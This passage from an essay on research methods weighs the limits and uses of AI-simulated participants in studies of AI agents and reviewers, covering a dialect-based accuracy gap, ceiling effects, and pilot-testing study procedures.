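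Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task only five times with simulated customers, and an agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The agent would probably have scored above 0% on these tasks if the researchers had run them again with the same simulated customers. This can't explain why people had less success on the moderately difficult tasks, but chance may have played a part there, since each level had only three tasks.

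The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of requests from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those from speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a study with a single simulated customer would miss.

Gröner and Chiou compared two methods for learning a person's writing preferences from their edits. With simulated participants, both methods soon produced summaries that needed less editing than those from a system that learned nothing. With real people, only one method improved significantly over time, and the improvement may not have been genuine. Participants using that method showed signs of fatigue, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. The simulated participants didn't get tired, and when they edited summaries for children, their versions were almost twice as long as those by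 real people.

The simulated participants in the writing study were based on GPT-4o, an old model. Newer models may imitate people better, but their greater ability could make them worse substitutes in a study of checking. The AI reviewers in Chen and colleagues' restaurant study caught nearly every error, while people in the studies of agents often catch only about half. In a comparison of two interfaces using such reviewers, a ceiling effect would probably hide any real difference. Instructing a model to be careless wouldn't solve this, because the researchers would be deciding in advance how often it misses errors.

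Simulated participants are more useful for testing the procedure. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with AI models as participants. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew well, and together they reviewed 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details that the tool had flagged. They thought it would help them develop studies before recruiting people, but stressed that simulated results can't replace human evidence.

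A team comparing two assistants could test every version of its counterbalancing plan with simulated participants. The team could then check whether each task appears with the right system, whether the logs record every verdict, and whether the analysis works on a complete set of data. Finding faults before the first session is especially valuable when only twelve suitable people are available. The team should delete the simulated answers afterward so that nobody mistakes them for data about people.
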